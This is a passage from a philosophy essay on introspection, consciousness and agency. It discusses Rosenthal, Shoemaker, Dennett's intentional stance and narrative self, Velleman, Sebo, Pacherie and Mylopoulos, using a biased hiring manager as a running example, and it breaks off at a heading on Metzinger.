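Rosenthal adds that even if some higher-order state does help to settle the conflict, it may not be the kind that makes a desire conscious. A higher-order state can do that only if it represents one as being in a certain state. A process could help to settle the conflict by registering that two desires clash and what would remove the clash, without representing anyone as having those desires. In line with this suggestion, *Metacognition*, a review of research on how people monitor their own thinking, cites findings that people can adjust their behaviour after an error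 without reporting that they made one.

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls raised a harder problem. He argued that to find mistakes in a long chain of reasoning, we need higher-order thoughts about each step. Rosenthal answers that a mistaken step will probably conflict with something else we believe, which will show us where the mistake is. But some bad steps don't conflict with anything. Suppose the manager reasons that all her good hires have been graduates, that Ben is a graduate, and that Ben will therefore be a good hire. She may have no other belief that conflicts with any of this, yet the conclusion doesn't follow. Rosenthal could say that she can discover this by asking whether the premises support the conclusion, a question about hires and graduates that she can ask without thinking about her own mind. This seems a better reply than the one about conflicting beliefs.

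The same distinction helps answer an argument by the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. He accepted that ordinary beliefs and desires can make an action rational, but he thought that changing one's beliefs and desires rationally requires second-order ones, such as a belief that two of one's beliefs conflict and a desire for one's beliefs to be consistent. Rosenthal replies that we often adjust our reasoning without monitoring it, and that whether beliefs fit together rationally depends on their contents, not on whether we are aware of them.

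Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare include the reply that, even if most belief revision is automatic, people also act to resolve inconsistencies, for example by running another experiment, and only beliefs about their own beliefs could make these actions rational. But beliefs about the world can also make them rational. A doctor with conflicting evidence about whether a drug works can order a new trial because she wants to find out, without considering what she currently believes about the drug.

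People need second-order beliefs more when the evidence is about themselves. Someone who has been drinking may feel sure that she can drive safely, but she should distrust that judgement because it is her own. Similarly, the manager can't set out to correct her preference for youth until she believes she has one, though she could learn about it from her hiring record, without introspecting. Roush (2016) argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that even a gross failure to know one's own beliefs need not expose a person to sure loss, meaning a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. On her account, people can use decision theory to manage possible failures of self-knowledge, such as implicit bias.

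Shoemaker also argued, more ambitiously, that *self-blindness* is impossible. A self-blind person would have normal intelligence, rationality and concepts, but could learn about her own beliefs only in the ways other people could learn about them. Shoemaker thought that anyone with these abilities would behave exactly like someone who was aware of her beliefs. For example, she would see the absurdity of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining", so she would learn to say that she believed it was raining whenever she was ready to say that it was. *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003) objects that Shoemaker confuses introspective awareness with self-knowledge, which a person could get in other ways. In *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, Parrott argues that even if self-blindness is impossible, our beliefs can be entirely separate from our beliefs about them.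 If so, Rosenthal could accept Shoemaker's conclusion without giving up his own theory.

If Shoemaker is right, any rational being with concepts like ours can know its own beliefs. It doesn't follow that such a being knows why it does each thing it does. His argument also doesn't apply to an animal that has no concept of belief, since having that concept is one of the abilities the argument assumes.

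### What conscious thinking is good for

George Seli accepts a higher-order theory but thinks Rosenthal underrates the usefulness of conscious states. In *The utility of conscious thinking on higher-order theory* (2012), he agrees with Rosenthal that higher-order thoughts do not improve the thinking they are about, but argues that they allow people to reason about the fact that they are thinking. Someone stuck on a hard problem may judge that she is getting nowhere and decide to return to it after lunch. She can't reach that judgement by considering only the problem. This would also explain why complex thinking tends to be conscious. People have more reason to check how their thinking is going when it is difficult, so higher-order thoughts are more useful then.

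Seli (2013), in *The Causal Role of State Consciousness*, extends this account to volitions. If I am aware that I intend to do something, I can consider whether to go on intending it. An unconscious intention might guide my behaviour just as well, but I couldn't reconsider it. The manager, for example, can rewrite an advert until it attracts young people, but she can't ask herself whether to stop trying to attract them while she doesn't know she is trying.

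Seli observes that people also connect conscious willing with responsibility. If a man who left the milk out says he didn't do it consciously, we tend to blame him less, though we don't usually excuse him completely. This leniency doesn't show whether he was acting on a goal.

Seli's work also qualifies one of Rosenthal's examples of unconscious thinking, in which the solution to a problem suddenly occurs to someone who has stopped thinking about it. That person has normally worked on the problem consciously beforehand, or at least consciously wanted to solve it, so her unconscious thinking serves a goal that was once conscious.

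### Automatic actions and their history

According to Schlosser, whether an automatic action is intentional can depend on this kind of history. Psychologists have estimated that people consciously control only about 5% of their behaviour. If only consciously controlled actions were intentional, very little of what we do would be intentional. Schlosser wants to avoid that result, but he also denies that an action is intentional just because an unconscious goal starts and guides it.

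Schlosser starts from Davidson's cook, who seasons a stew absent-mindedly. He suggests that her action seems intentional because we assume that she has seasoned many stews before, sometimes with the conscious intention of improving the taste. Her present action is intentional in a derivative way. In general, Schlosser counts an action as intentional if a conscious intention starts and guides it, or if it comes from a habit that the agent formed by acting on such an intention or consciously endorsed later. For habits, the intention must still be accessible to the agent, and she must still be disposed to endorse it.

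Schlosser applies this to five ways in which a stereotype might affect how someone treats a member of a group:

| What happens | Is the action intentional? |
|---|---|
| She notices the stereotype coming to mind, deliberates and consciously decides what to do | Yes |
| She notices the stereotype and consciously forms an intention without deliberating | Yes |
| She notices the stereotype but not the goal that it triggers | Only if she has a habit with the right history |
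| She notices neither the stereotype nor the goal | Only if she has a habit with the right history |
| She notices nothing, and the stereotype triggers her behaviour without any goal | Only if she has a habit with the right history |

People may pick up a link between a stereotype and a goal from their society without ever having consciously acted on it. If the link then leads someone to pursue the goal without realising it, Schlosser says her behaviour is goal-directed but not intentional. The manager seems to fit this description. She never consciously set out to favour the young, and if she would be appalled to discover that she does, she doesn't endorse it either.

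How often people pursue goals in this way is an open question. Much of the evidence comes from priming experiments, in which words about rudeness or helping, for example, appeared to change how participants behaved afterwards. Schlosser acknowledges that several attempts to repeat well-known experiments failed or found smaller effects, though he doubts that all the effects are illusory.

Schlosser and Rosenthal disagree about whether an action is intentional just because a volition causes and guides it. Schlosser argues that it isn't, relying partly on intuition and partly on surveys in which people called an action intentional only if the agent was aware of her intention. Rosenthal can reply that people would have this intuition even if it were false, because they notice only the intentional actions whose volitions are conscious. This reply weakens the evidence against Rosenthal's first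 premise but doesn't support the premise itself.

Schlosser's view also has an awkward consequence for a second cook, who learned to add spice by copying her mother and has never thought about it. The same kind of unconscious state guides her action, and if asked why she added the spice, she would give the same answer as Davidson's cook. Schlosser has to say that she isn't adding it intentionally, at least until she consciously endorses the habit. One may reasonably doubt that her past makes this much difference. Even if Schlosser is right about her, he doesn't claim that she must be aware of a goal to act on it.

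### Seeming to have decided

A higher-order thought is a separate state from the decision it is about, so it might occur when there is no decision. Suppose Nora thinks she has decided to resign, but she hasn't. It seems to her that she has, and she would sincerely tell a friend so. Rosenthal and Weisberg say that how our mental lives appear to us depends entirely on our higher-order awareness. If so, Nora can't tell by introspection that the decision is missing.

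Rosenthal's theory doesn't predict that people are ever aware of a mental state that doesn't exist, and he points out that one could add a rule that they never are. But he thinks there is good evidence that people are sometimes wrong about their own states, and he regards awareness of a nonexistent state as a special case of this. One of his examples is dental patients who report pain although the relevant nerves are dead. They mistake their fear and the vibration of the drill for pain. After the dentist explains this, they feel only the vibration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that the patients may have vividly imagined pain, or that their expectation of pain may have caused some. So the example doesn't clearly involve a higher-order thought without a target.

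Philosophers also disagree about what the patient would experience if he had such a thought. Rosenthal would say that it could be just as if he were in pain. Rocco Gennaro, another higher-order theorist, holds that without a first-order state there is no conscious state at all. In *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness*, Farrell (2017) considers an argument that the possibility of such a thought leads to a contradiction, and concludes that higher-order theories can't explain what experience is like.

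We don't have to resolve this to see that Nora hasn't decided to resign, even if she seems to herself to have decided. A decision to resign would settle the question of whether to resign and guide what she does next, but she still volunteers for projects that start next year and has no plan for handing in her notice. The view that seeming to be in a state is enough for being in it is much more tempting for pain than for decisions. Even for pain, Ned Block objects that a mere thought that one is in pain shouldn't be expected to matter to us in all the ways that pain does.

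Rosenthal's theory implies that Nora's thought can't stand in for the missing decision. He and Weisberg hold that a higher-order thought has to assert that one is in a state, and that no single state can have two different attitudes, such as asserting and doubting. Deciding to do something is a different attitude from asserting that one has decided. Nora's thought is also about what she has decided, whereas a decision to resign has resigning as its content. If volitions cause actions because of their contents, we shouldn't expect her thought to have the effects a decision would.

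Her thought may still affect what she does. She might tell her partner she is leaving, feel bound by what she said and hand in her notice a week later. She would then resign intentionally, but because of a decision she made later than she thought. Rosenthal accepts that false higher-order thoughts could influence later thinking, though he expects their influence to be brief.

Rosenthal claims that a decision and the thought that one has made it are separate states. If so, it is hard to deny that Nora could think she has decided to resign when she hasn't. Someone might object that sincerely thinking "I've decided to resign" just is deciding to resign. People do sometimes make up their minds while saying such things, but those cases include a decision, so they aren't examples of a thought without a target. Ruling out Nora's case would require showing that nobody can believe she has decided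 without having decided.

### Higher-order thoughts as a test of agency

Nora's colleague Paul, by contrast, has decided to resign without being aware of it. He turns down projects that start next year, takes his books home and has lunch with a recruiter, he says just to keep in touch. If we tested for decisions by looking for higher-order thoughts, we would credit Nora with a decision she hasn't made and miss the one that is guiding Paul.

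The test would also exclude most or all animals, if Rosenthal is right. He believes that animals without language have many thoughts and desires, but he sees little reason to think these are conscious. To have a higher-order thought about a desire, an animal would need a concept of desire, and he thinks such concepts probably develop only with language. Anyone who accepts his theory of consciousness and requires higher-order thoughts for agency must therefore say a dog digging for a bone is probably not acting on its desire for the bone.

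Someone can have an accurate higher-order thought about a desire and still not know why she acted. The manager may be right that she wants experienced staff, but she is wrong that this is why she chose Ben. On Rosenthal's theory, for her desire to be conscious she needs only to think, correctly, that she has it, and she need not know what it caused.

Asking people what they have decided doesn't solve the problem, because a sincere answer expresses a higher-order thought. Nora's answer is good evidence that she thinks she has decided, but whether it is also good evidence that she *has* decided depends on how reliable such thoughts are. Her behaviour isn't conclusive either, since people sometimes make a decision and then lose their nerve. But if that happened to Nora, we might find a half-written resignation letter, or a project she turned down earlier. If Paul's company offers him a promotion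 and he finds a reason to refuse it, and another when the offer improves, that is evidence that he has decided to leave, even if he says he is staying.

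## Dennett on goals, selves and the stories people tell about themselves

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we find out what anyone wants from what they do, and that having a goal is no more than being predictable in this way. For example, if Paul plans to leave his job but tells no one, a colleague could still work it out from the projects he turns down. Dennett also thought that a self is like a character in a story that a human being tells. One could accept his account of goals and still think he was wrong about selves.

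### Predicting behaviour from goals

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the stove. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

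Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably, and in quantity, really has beliefs and desires, even if it can't say anything about them. The stance works on people almost all the time, on most other mammals most of the time, and even on clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that danger has passed.

Dennett argues that nobody has to take the intentional stance, but whether it would work is a matter of fact, however much the observer knows. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict Wall Street particle by particle, with no use for beliefs and desires. Dennett replies that they would still miss what different ways of ordering shares have in common. If a broker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict how his fingers will move on the phone, but countless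 other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market because they would also have been ways of ordering the shares.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett used an idea from information theory to explain what the Martians miss. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose the manager's last 200 decisions were all choices between a younger and an older applicant. Listing the results takes 200 bits, one for each decision. If "she picks the younger one" is right 190 times, we can state that rule and list the ten exceptions. It takes 8 bits to identify one decision out of 200, so the exceptions take 80 bits. The rule itself adds some length, but that length stays the same however long the record gets. If "she picks the more experienced one" is right only half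 the time, its hundred exceptions take 800 bits, which is longer than the plain list.

A rule like this would fit a habit as well as a goal. But the intentional stance also lets us predict things the rule doesn't cover, such as what the manager does with her adverts.

### Thermostats and lecterns

One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything. Dennett's example is the lectern he is speaking from, which behaves as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

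He is more generous to the thermostat, which he is willing to credit with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. He admits that these are beliefs in a very thin sense, because the thermostat has no concept of heat and the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But suppose we let it recognise shivering people by sight, teach it enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and enable it to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The more we add, the fewer other jobs it could do, until we can't imagine it working as anything but a system for heating rooms. Dennett thinks it then has beliefs about heat, and that there was no "magic moment" at which it acquired them.

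The simple thermostat cannot act on a goal in the sense that Romeo and the manager can, because it has only one means to its end. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat will keep signalling to it, just as the iron filings keep pressing against the card. The improved thermostat does much better because it can change its fuel supplier.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests another way to draw the line. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. The animal's desire for food unites them. The thermostat closes its switch in the same way every time, so we can explain everything it does without mentioning wants. The manager is like the animal, because her adverts, her choices between applicants and any trip to a job fair have little in common except that they bring in young people.

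### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block described a harder case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write every sensible conversation up to a certain length and store them in a machine. Whenever someone says something, the machine finds a stored conversation whose beginning matches the conversation so far and prints the next line. It would answer as sensibly as a person, but Block thought the intelligence would be the programmers' and not the machine's. If the machine were trying to borrow money, it would switch to a new argument when the old one failed, so from the intentional stance it would look like a system with a goal.

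*True Believers* doesn't mention this machine, but it makes a relevant point. Dennett notes that when engineers give a system slightly more to deal with, its complexity tends to grow disproportionately. Suppose there are only a thousand sensible things to say at each turn. A conversation in which the machine's partner speaks thirty times could then go in 10<sup>90</sup> ways, while the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. So anything that really talks like a person must have some way of producing its replies, rather than storing them all in advance. Dennett can therefore say that his purely behavioural test severely limits what a true believer can be like inside.

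A lookup machine that someone could actually build would soon be distinguishable from the manager. If it stored twenty adverts, it could imitate her only until she wrote her twenty-first.

That deals with the practical worry that we might mistake a lookup machine for a thinker, but not with Block's argument, which is about what would be true if the machine existed. Dennett's thesis implies that the machine would have beliefs and goals. He could avoid this by requiring a system to work out what to do rather than look it up, but then predictable behaviour would no longer be enough. His choice makes little difference to the question of introspection, because a system can work out what to do without knowing anything about how it does so.

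### When words and conduct disagree

The manager says she wants experience, and Dennett says that a person's unforced word is the best evidence of what she wants. But he also says that when people deceive themselves, the intentional stance gives no clear and stable answer about what they believe and desire. He thinks there may then be no fact of the matter about exactly which beliefs and desires they have.

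Dennett distinguishes beliefs from opinions, which in his technical sense are commitments to the truth of particular sentences. If the manager holds the opinion "I hire for experience", we can use it to predict what she will tell her boss, but not reliably whom she will hire.

There may still be no fact about exactly what she wants. It could be youth, energy or people who won't argue with her. We could learn more by seeing how she treated an energetic applicant of fifty-five and a listless graduate, though her choices might not settle the question. But none of these possible goals is experience, and each explains why she rewrites the adverts. So Dennett can say that she has a goal she doesn't acknowledge, even if it is not precise.

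### Gilbert

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), Dennett compares the self to a centre of gravity. A chair tips over when its centre of gravity is no longer above its base, so the centre of gravity helps to explain what the chair does. But it isn't one of the chair's parts. It has a location but no mass or colour, and a ring's centre of gravity is in the empty space in the middle. Dennett argues that looking for the self in the brain is as misguided as looking for the centre of gravity among the chair's atoms. He considers the self an abstraction that we use to organise what a human being says and does, namely the main character of that person's autobiography.

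Dennett thinks we answer questions about ourselves somewhat as a novelist answers questions about a character. Fictional characters have gaps that real people don't. Sherlock Holmes neither has nor lacks a mole on his left shoulder blade, because nothing in the stories settles it. If readers asked the novelist John Updike what his character Rabbit Angstrom was like as a young basketball player, Updike would make up an answer, and from then on it would be true of Rabbit. On Dennett's view, a woman who explains for the first time why she became a teacher may similarly be deciding what her reason was rather than reporting it.

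This can't be what happens when the manager explains her choices. Her record already shows how much youth counted in the last two hundred of them, so she has no gap to fill. If she says youth counted for nothing, she is wrong.

Dennett argues that a story doesn't need a self as its author, using a thought experiment about a novel-writing machine. Its designers have programmed it to write novels, but no particular novel. They switch it on, and it prints "Call me Gilbert", followed by what appears to be Gilbert's autobiography. Dennett stipulates that the machine is not conscious and doesn't know that it is creating a character. The designers didn't invent Gilbert either, so his creator was not a self.

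Dennett then puts the computer on wheels and gives it a camera, and the novel starts to match the robot's life. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon includes someone who looks like you hitting Gilbert with a bat. When the robot gets locked in a closet, it calls "Help me!", and when you let it out, it sends a thank-you note signed "Love, Gilbert". The story is now largely true, yet Dennett maintains that the robot's computer still doesn't know what it is doing, and that the same is true of your brain.

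One might object that anything able to write a passable novel can't be as dumb as Dennett says. But if we grant him the machine, it follows that a coherent story in the first person, even a true one, doesn't prove that someone inside watched the decisions and reported on them. (Dennett also appeals to split-brain patients, whose cerebral hemispheres surgeons have disconnected.)

So far, Gilbert's story covers events that anyone in the building could have seen. But it could be just as fluent and still be wrong about why they happened. Suppose the robot goes to the closet because its batteries are low, but in the story Gilbert goes because he wants some time alone. The manager likewise gives a correct account of which adverts she rewrote and whom she hired, but is wrong about why she did so.

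### A robot that does what it says

The American philosopher David Velleman accepts that people make up the characters they present as themselves, but he denies that these characters are unreal. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) points out that a robot clever enough to thank you for letting it out of the closet could also warn you beforehand, "I'm going into the closet, don't lock the door", and then go in because it had said so. Like Dennett's robot, Velleman's changes its story to fit its life, but it also acts in ways that fit the story it has already told.

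He argues that Dennett needs this too. Dennett had suggested that patients with multiple personalities are like novelists who have written more than one main character. But when such a patient switches personality, her posture, handwriting and plans change along with her story. If she were just a collection of independent systems, one could control her feet while another controlled her speech. The changes happen together because her story affects what she does, as well as the other way round.

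Suppose the robot's batteries are running low and there are new ones in the supply closet. Meanwhile, a professor wants a book from the library. We can give each errand a number for how strongly it pulls the robot, and let the robot's tendency to do what it says add 2 to whichever place it names:

| Pull of the closet | Pull of the library | What the robot says | Totals (closet, library) | Where it goes |
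|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | "I'm going to the closet" | 7, 4 | Closet |
| 5 | 4 | "I'm going to the library" | 5, 6 | Library |
| 9 | 4 | "I'm going to the library" | 9, 6 | Closet |

When the pulls are 5 and 4, the robot will go wherever it says it will. Velleman thinks the part of the robot that tells the story can then literally *decide* where it goes. That part continues the story in the way that makes most sense given the robot's circumstances and the errands competing for control, and Velleman thinks these considerations are the robot's reasons. If the pull of the closet is 9, what the robot says makes no difference, which Velleman compares to weakness of will.

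On this view, Gilbert is both invented and real. The robot's story describes someone who does things partly because he says he will, and this is true of the robot. Velleman calls the storytelling part of the robot its self. The whole robot is the agent, because this part can settle, for reasons, what the robot does.

Velleman cites an experiment in which people who predicted that they would vote did so at a higher rate than average, and he suggests that some of them voted because they had predicted it. The comparison alone is weak evidence, because people who are keen to vote are more likely to predict that they will. He also cites findings that people act more angrily or shyly when experimenters lead them to interpret their feelings as anger or shyness. If so, a story can influence behaviour even when it is false.

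Velleman requires more self-knowledge than Dennett does, because his robot needs some idea of its own errands to tell which continuation of its story makes sense. But he is explaining what it takes to decide for reasons and govern oneself. A robot with the same errands but no story about itself would still fetch its batteries, and would look elsewhere if the closet were empty.

The manager's story could also affect her choices when they are close. By her revealed weights, Ruth scored 0.53 below Ben. If telling herself that she hires for experience adds 0.2 to the more experienced applicant's score, Ruth still loses easily. But an older, more experienced applicant who was only 0.1 behind would get the job, and the manager's professed goal would be one of the causes of her choice. In choosing Ben over Ruth, she resembles the robot that says it is going to the library and goes to the closet.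 But the robot would soon notice that it was in a closet and correct its story, whereas the manager sees nothing in her office that would show her that Ben's age decided the matter.

### Who is telling the story

Rudder Baker (2016), in *Making sense of ourselves*, objects that Dennett uses "us" sometimes for human beings and sometimes for the fictional characters. When he writes that we are all "virtuoso novelists", for example, he can't mean the characters, because they are what the novelists are supposed to produce. Baker also criticises the philosopher Marya Schechtman's view that self-narratives create persons, arguing that a person must exist before there can be a self-narrative.

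In *Artifactual selves*, Dennett (2016) replies that Baker overlooks a kind of fiction that isn't an illusion. No sailor has ever seen the Equator, for example, but it would be silly to say that ships only seem to cross it. He also compares selves to dollars, poems and software, which aren't made of any material but depend on material things to carry them. People try to make sense of complicated activities, including their own, by supposing that those activities all come from one central source of meaning and intention.

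Dennett's account of the self explains how a self could be abstract without being an illusion, but not who posits it. His best answer is that human beings do, and that they can do so without already being selves in his sense, because the intentional stance applies to them directly. If so, his account of the self is compatible with his account of goals. The human being who runs the department wants young staff, while the character she describes when she talks about herself wants experienced staff. But if human beings already have goals, make plans and tell stories, it is less clear what the character explains.

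Hiller, in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, doubts that the character in a person's story can unify a messy life. He imagines a novel about a woman called Eve in which the second half reveals that "Eve" was two different women all along. Readers had assumed that she was one person, but the words on the page never made her one. Readers also fill gaps in a story by assuming that its characters are like real people. If real people are not unified, readers should assume that the characters aren't either.

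### Sebo's alternative

Sebo, in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, thinks that Dennett was right to compare the self to a centre of gravity but didn't apply the comparison consistently. An object's centre of gravity doesn't depend on anyone's story. Mine stays where it is even if I sincerely believe that my head weighs a hundred pounds. But if my self is the main character of the story I tell, a mistake in the story changes my self, which then can't explain what I do. Sebo imagines Tim, who thinks of himself as a loving brother but is in fact hostile. If Tim punches his brother, it would be absurd to say that he did it because the main character of his autobiography is loving.

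Sebo distinguishes three accounts of a person: the full truth, which is too complicated to use; the simple story she actually tells, which may be false; and the simple and roughly accurate story she is *trying* to tell. Sebo identifies the self with the main character of this last story, and treats that character as an average of her real dispositions. Someone who is 60% confident that God exists when she is with religious friends, and 40% confident when she is with atheists, has a self that is 50% confident. She may never actually be 50% confident, but Sebo thinks the simplification is accurate enough for everyday explanation and prediction.

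Dennett's view fits the manager well. If youth has a weight of 0.9 when she recruits for sales and 0.7 when she recruits for accounts, and she does both equally often, then the weight that belongs to her self is the average, 0.8, whatever she says about her decisions.

Dispositions are harder to average when they differ in kind. The manager is disposed to choose young people, but also to say, and feel sure, that she chooses experienced ones. Averaging these would give someone who half wants young staff and half believes that she does, which doesn't describe the manager. It seems better to attribute both dispositions to her and say that they conflict.

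### What stories have to do with responsibility

None of this yet tells us whether the manager is to blame. A thermostat can have a goal in Dennett's sense, but there is no point in blaming it. In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), Dennett discussed six conditions that something must meet to be a person in the moral sense:

1. It is rational.
2. Others can ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to it.
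3. Others take a certain attitude towards it, or treat it in a certain way.
4. It can treat others in that way in return, which involves having beliefs about their beliefs and desires.
5. It can communicate in language.
6. It is conscious in some special way, such as being self-conscious.

The first three conditions go together and are enough to make something an intentional system. Clams and chess computers can meet them. Dennett argued that each later condition depends on the ones before it, and that even all six might not be sufficient for personhood.

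The last condition matters most for the manager. Dennett explained it with Elizabeth Anscombe's "Why?" question. He wrote that people are responsible for an action under a description only if they were aware of it under that description. Otherwise they can't explain what they were doing, and we have no special reason to ask them. Being able to give reasons matters because only someone who can give them can be argued into or out of a course of action.

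By this standard, the manager is responsible for rewriting the adverts and for hiring Ben, but not for favouring the young. Yet Dennett's explanation doesn't clearly support that result. If what matters is whether argument can change what she does, then it also matters how she would react if someone showed her the two hundred decisions. She might be appalled and stop. She can listen to reason about this, even though nobody has yet given her a reason to think about it.

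In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett illustrated the lack of this ability with a digger wasp. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checks inside. Each time an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, even after dozens of repetitions. Checking is sensible, but she can't take into account that she has just done it. Dennett argued that people can notice and reconsider what they are doing far better than the wasp can, though not perfectly. He also warned that if you make yourself really small, you can treat almost everything as external to you. The manager would be doing this if she looked at her record and said that her bias, not she, had chosen Ben.

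He returned to this in *Freedom Evolves* (2003), where he argued that a decision can be mine before I become conscious of it, because making up my mind is spread over time and across my brain, and the unconscious parts of that process are mine too. He also suggested that people become responsible partly because others treat them as if they already were. Parents ask children "Why did you do that?" before the children have good answers, and the children learn to think about their reasons because they expect to be asked.

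If Dennett is right about this, a person's story about herself is useful even when it is partly wrong, because it gives other people something to argue with. Velleman's account explains how their arguments could have an effect, because she may change her behaviour to match a revised story.

With the manager, that connection is broken. She can give reasons for hiring Ben and listen to objections. If a colleague convinces her that experience matters even more than she thought, she will say so at the next meeting and may raise her reported weight from 0.8 to 0.9. But her revealed weight for experience is 0.1, and unless her new conviction changes that, she will still choose Ben over Ruth. The colleague's argument addressed the self she describes in her story, so to change whom she hires, he would probably do better to show her the record.

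## Accounts that require an agent to represent itself

The manager's story about herself is only one of the ways in which she represents herself. When she reaches for her coffee, for example, her brain has to keep track of where her arm is. Some philosophers and writers on AI think that agents need a self-model, meaning a representation of themselves. It is tempting to infer that agents need introspective access to their decisions, but a self-model can cover three quite different things:

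| What the self-model covers | The manager's case | An example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Where her body and powers end | She knows she can rewrite the advert but can't raise the salary | An amputee feels that he is moving his missing hand |
| Which events she is causing | She knows she is the one typing the new advert | A paralysed patient believes that she has just raised her arm |
| Why she decides as she does | She doesn't know that youth decides it | She thinks that experience decides it |

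The manager knows what she can do and what she is doing, so a theory could require both kinds of knowledge and still count her as an agent. Introspective access to her decisions concerns only why she decides as she does.

### How a reach comes to feel like one's own

People usually feel that they are the ones moving their arms. Psychologists call this the sense of agency, and many explain it with a theory of how the brain controls movement. *The phenomenology of action* (Pacherie, 2008) describes the theory in detail.

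Suppose the manager reaches for a cup 30 cm in front of her. Her brain computes a motor command and uses a copy of it to predict where her hand will end up. The prediction is 26 cm, 4 cm short of the cup, so her brain adjusts the command until the prediction is 30 cm. All this can happen before any feedback arrives from the arm. Then her eyes and muscles register that her hand has moved 29 cm. Her brain compares this with the prediction and can use the 1 cm difference to improve later predictions. It also compares the 29 cm with the 30 cm she was aiming for, which helps improve later commands.

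According to the comparator account of the sense of agency, a movement feels like one's own if the sensed result is close enough to the predicted one. If we stipulate that 3 cm is close enough, the account gives these results:

| What happens | Predicted movement | Sensed movement | Mismatch | Does it feel like her own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reaches for the cup | 30 cm | 29 cm | 1 cm | Yes |
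| She reaches, but someone knocks her arm | 30 cm | 20 cm | 10 cm | No |
| Someone else moves her relaxed arm | 0 cm | 30 cm | 30 cm | No |

A single threshold is too crude for the second case, because someone whose arm is knocked still feels that she was reaching. Pacherie can allow for this by separating the sense of having started an action from the sense of controlling it.

The brain can make these comparisons without the person knowing about them. Pacherie describes experiments in which Marc Jeannerod and his colleagues asked people to draw a line to a target. The participants couldn't see their hands, only the line on a screen, which a computer tilted to one side. If the line tilted 10 degrees to the right, they had to move 10 degrees to the left to hit the target. They did so accurately, but believed that their hands had gone where the line on the screen went. They noticed a problem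 and started to correct for it deliberately only when the tilt exceeded about 14 degrees, on average. Even then they misjudged how their hands had moved.

In another experiment, people were told to point at a green target but stop if it changed colour. When the target changed colour and jumped to a new place at the same time, people who were moving fast often followed it instead of stopping, which surprised and frustrated them. So the system that guides a hand to its target can work against what the person is trying to do.

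### Mylopoulos on awareness of acting

Mylopoulos, in *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness*, objects that people can make well-controlled movements that don't feel like their own. In anarchic hand syndrome, which brain damage often causes, one of the patient's hands does things he doesn't intend. One patient, JC, was turning the pages of a magazine with his left hand when an examiner touched his right hand with a pen. His right hand reached for the pen and followed it until it was a foot above the table, and JC didn't know that his arm was moving. A hand that follows a pen this well can't be producing large mismatches, so the comparator account implies that its movements should have felt like JC's own.

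Pacherie has a possible answer, because she thinks the brain also compares predictions with results at the level of a person's plans and immediate intentions. The movements of JC's right hand may have matched his motor system's predictions, but they didn't match anything he intended. But this answer makes the sense of agency depend on intentions, which is most of what Mylopoulos wants.

Her own account is that being aware of reaching for a cup is having the thought "I am reaching for the cup". People nearly always succeed when they intend to do something right now, so they acquire the habit of thinking that they are doing a thing as soon as they intend to do it. They drop the thought only if they notice that something has gone wrong. The thought is usually unconscious, like the higher-order thoughts in Rosenthal's theory.

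Mylopoulos argues that the thought by which someone is aware of acting can't simply be their intention to act. Someone straining at a heavy box that won't budge is aware of intending to lift it but isn't yet aware of lifting it. Also, an intention succeeds or fails, whereas awareness of doing something is accurate or inaccurate, like a belief.

Mylopoulos draws some of her evidence from Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which people moved a finger or wrist whenever they liked and used a clock to report when they had become aware of moving. The average time they gave was 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active. If these reports are right, people feel that they are acting before they get feedback from their bodies. A later experiment casts some doubt on the reports. A magnetic pulse applied to people's brains 200 milliseconds after a movement began made the reported time about 9 milliseconds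 later, so people may partly work out the time afterwards. Mylopoulos points out that the reported time was still about 41 milliseconds before the movement.

These timings don't refute every theory based on predictions, because the brain also makes its predictions before the arm moves. Mylopoulos has a better argument against them. A prediction of how a person's arm will look and feel could be the same whether she or someone else is going to move it, so the prediction doesn't explain why she feels that *she* is moving it.

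Her account also fits patients who deny that they are paralysed. When researchers asked such patients to draw straight lines with the healthy hand and circles with the paralysed one, the lines turned into ovals, as they do when healthy people draw both shapes at once. Patients who knew they were paralysed drew normal lines. The patients in denial therefore seem to have intended to move the paralysed hand, and Mylopoulos suggests that the thought "I am moving it" followed as usual. They may keep the thought because they are generally bad at giving up beliefs. In a game where each clue made a mystery word easier to guess, they were as confident after one clue as other people were after four.

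Mylopoulos doesn't say that agents need this awareness to act. On her account, the intention moves the arm, and the thought merely describes what is going on. When critics object that babies and animals can't have such sophisticated thoughts, she replies that babies and animals may act without any special awareness of what they are doing. Their actions don't seem to feel alien to them, but it doesn't follow that the actions feel like their own.

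Thoughts such as "I am reaching for the cup" also leave out why one is doing it. Pacherie borrows Kevin Falvey's example of a man who turns down a walk because he is making bread, although he is sitting on the couch with a newspaper while the dough rises. Nobody could tell from his movements what he is making. He knows because he has a plan, and if he reached the plan by conscious reasoning, he may also be able to say that he wants to treat his guests. But a plan gives a person access only to the reasons she considered. The manager cites experience because she considered it when she planned whom to hire.

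### Metzinger's self-model theory

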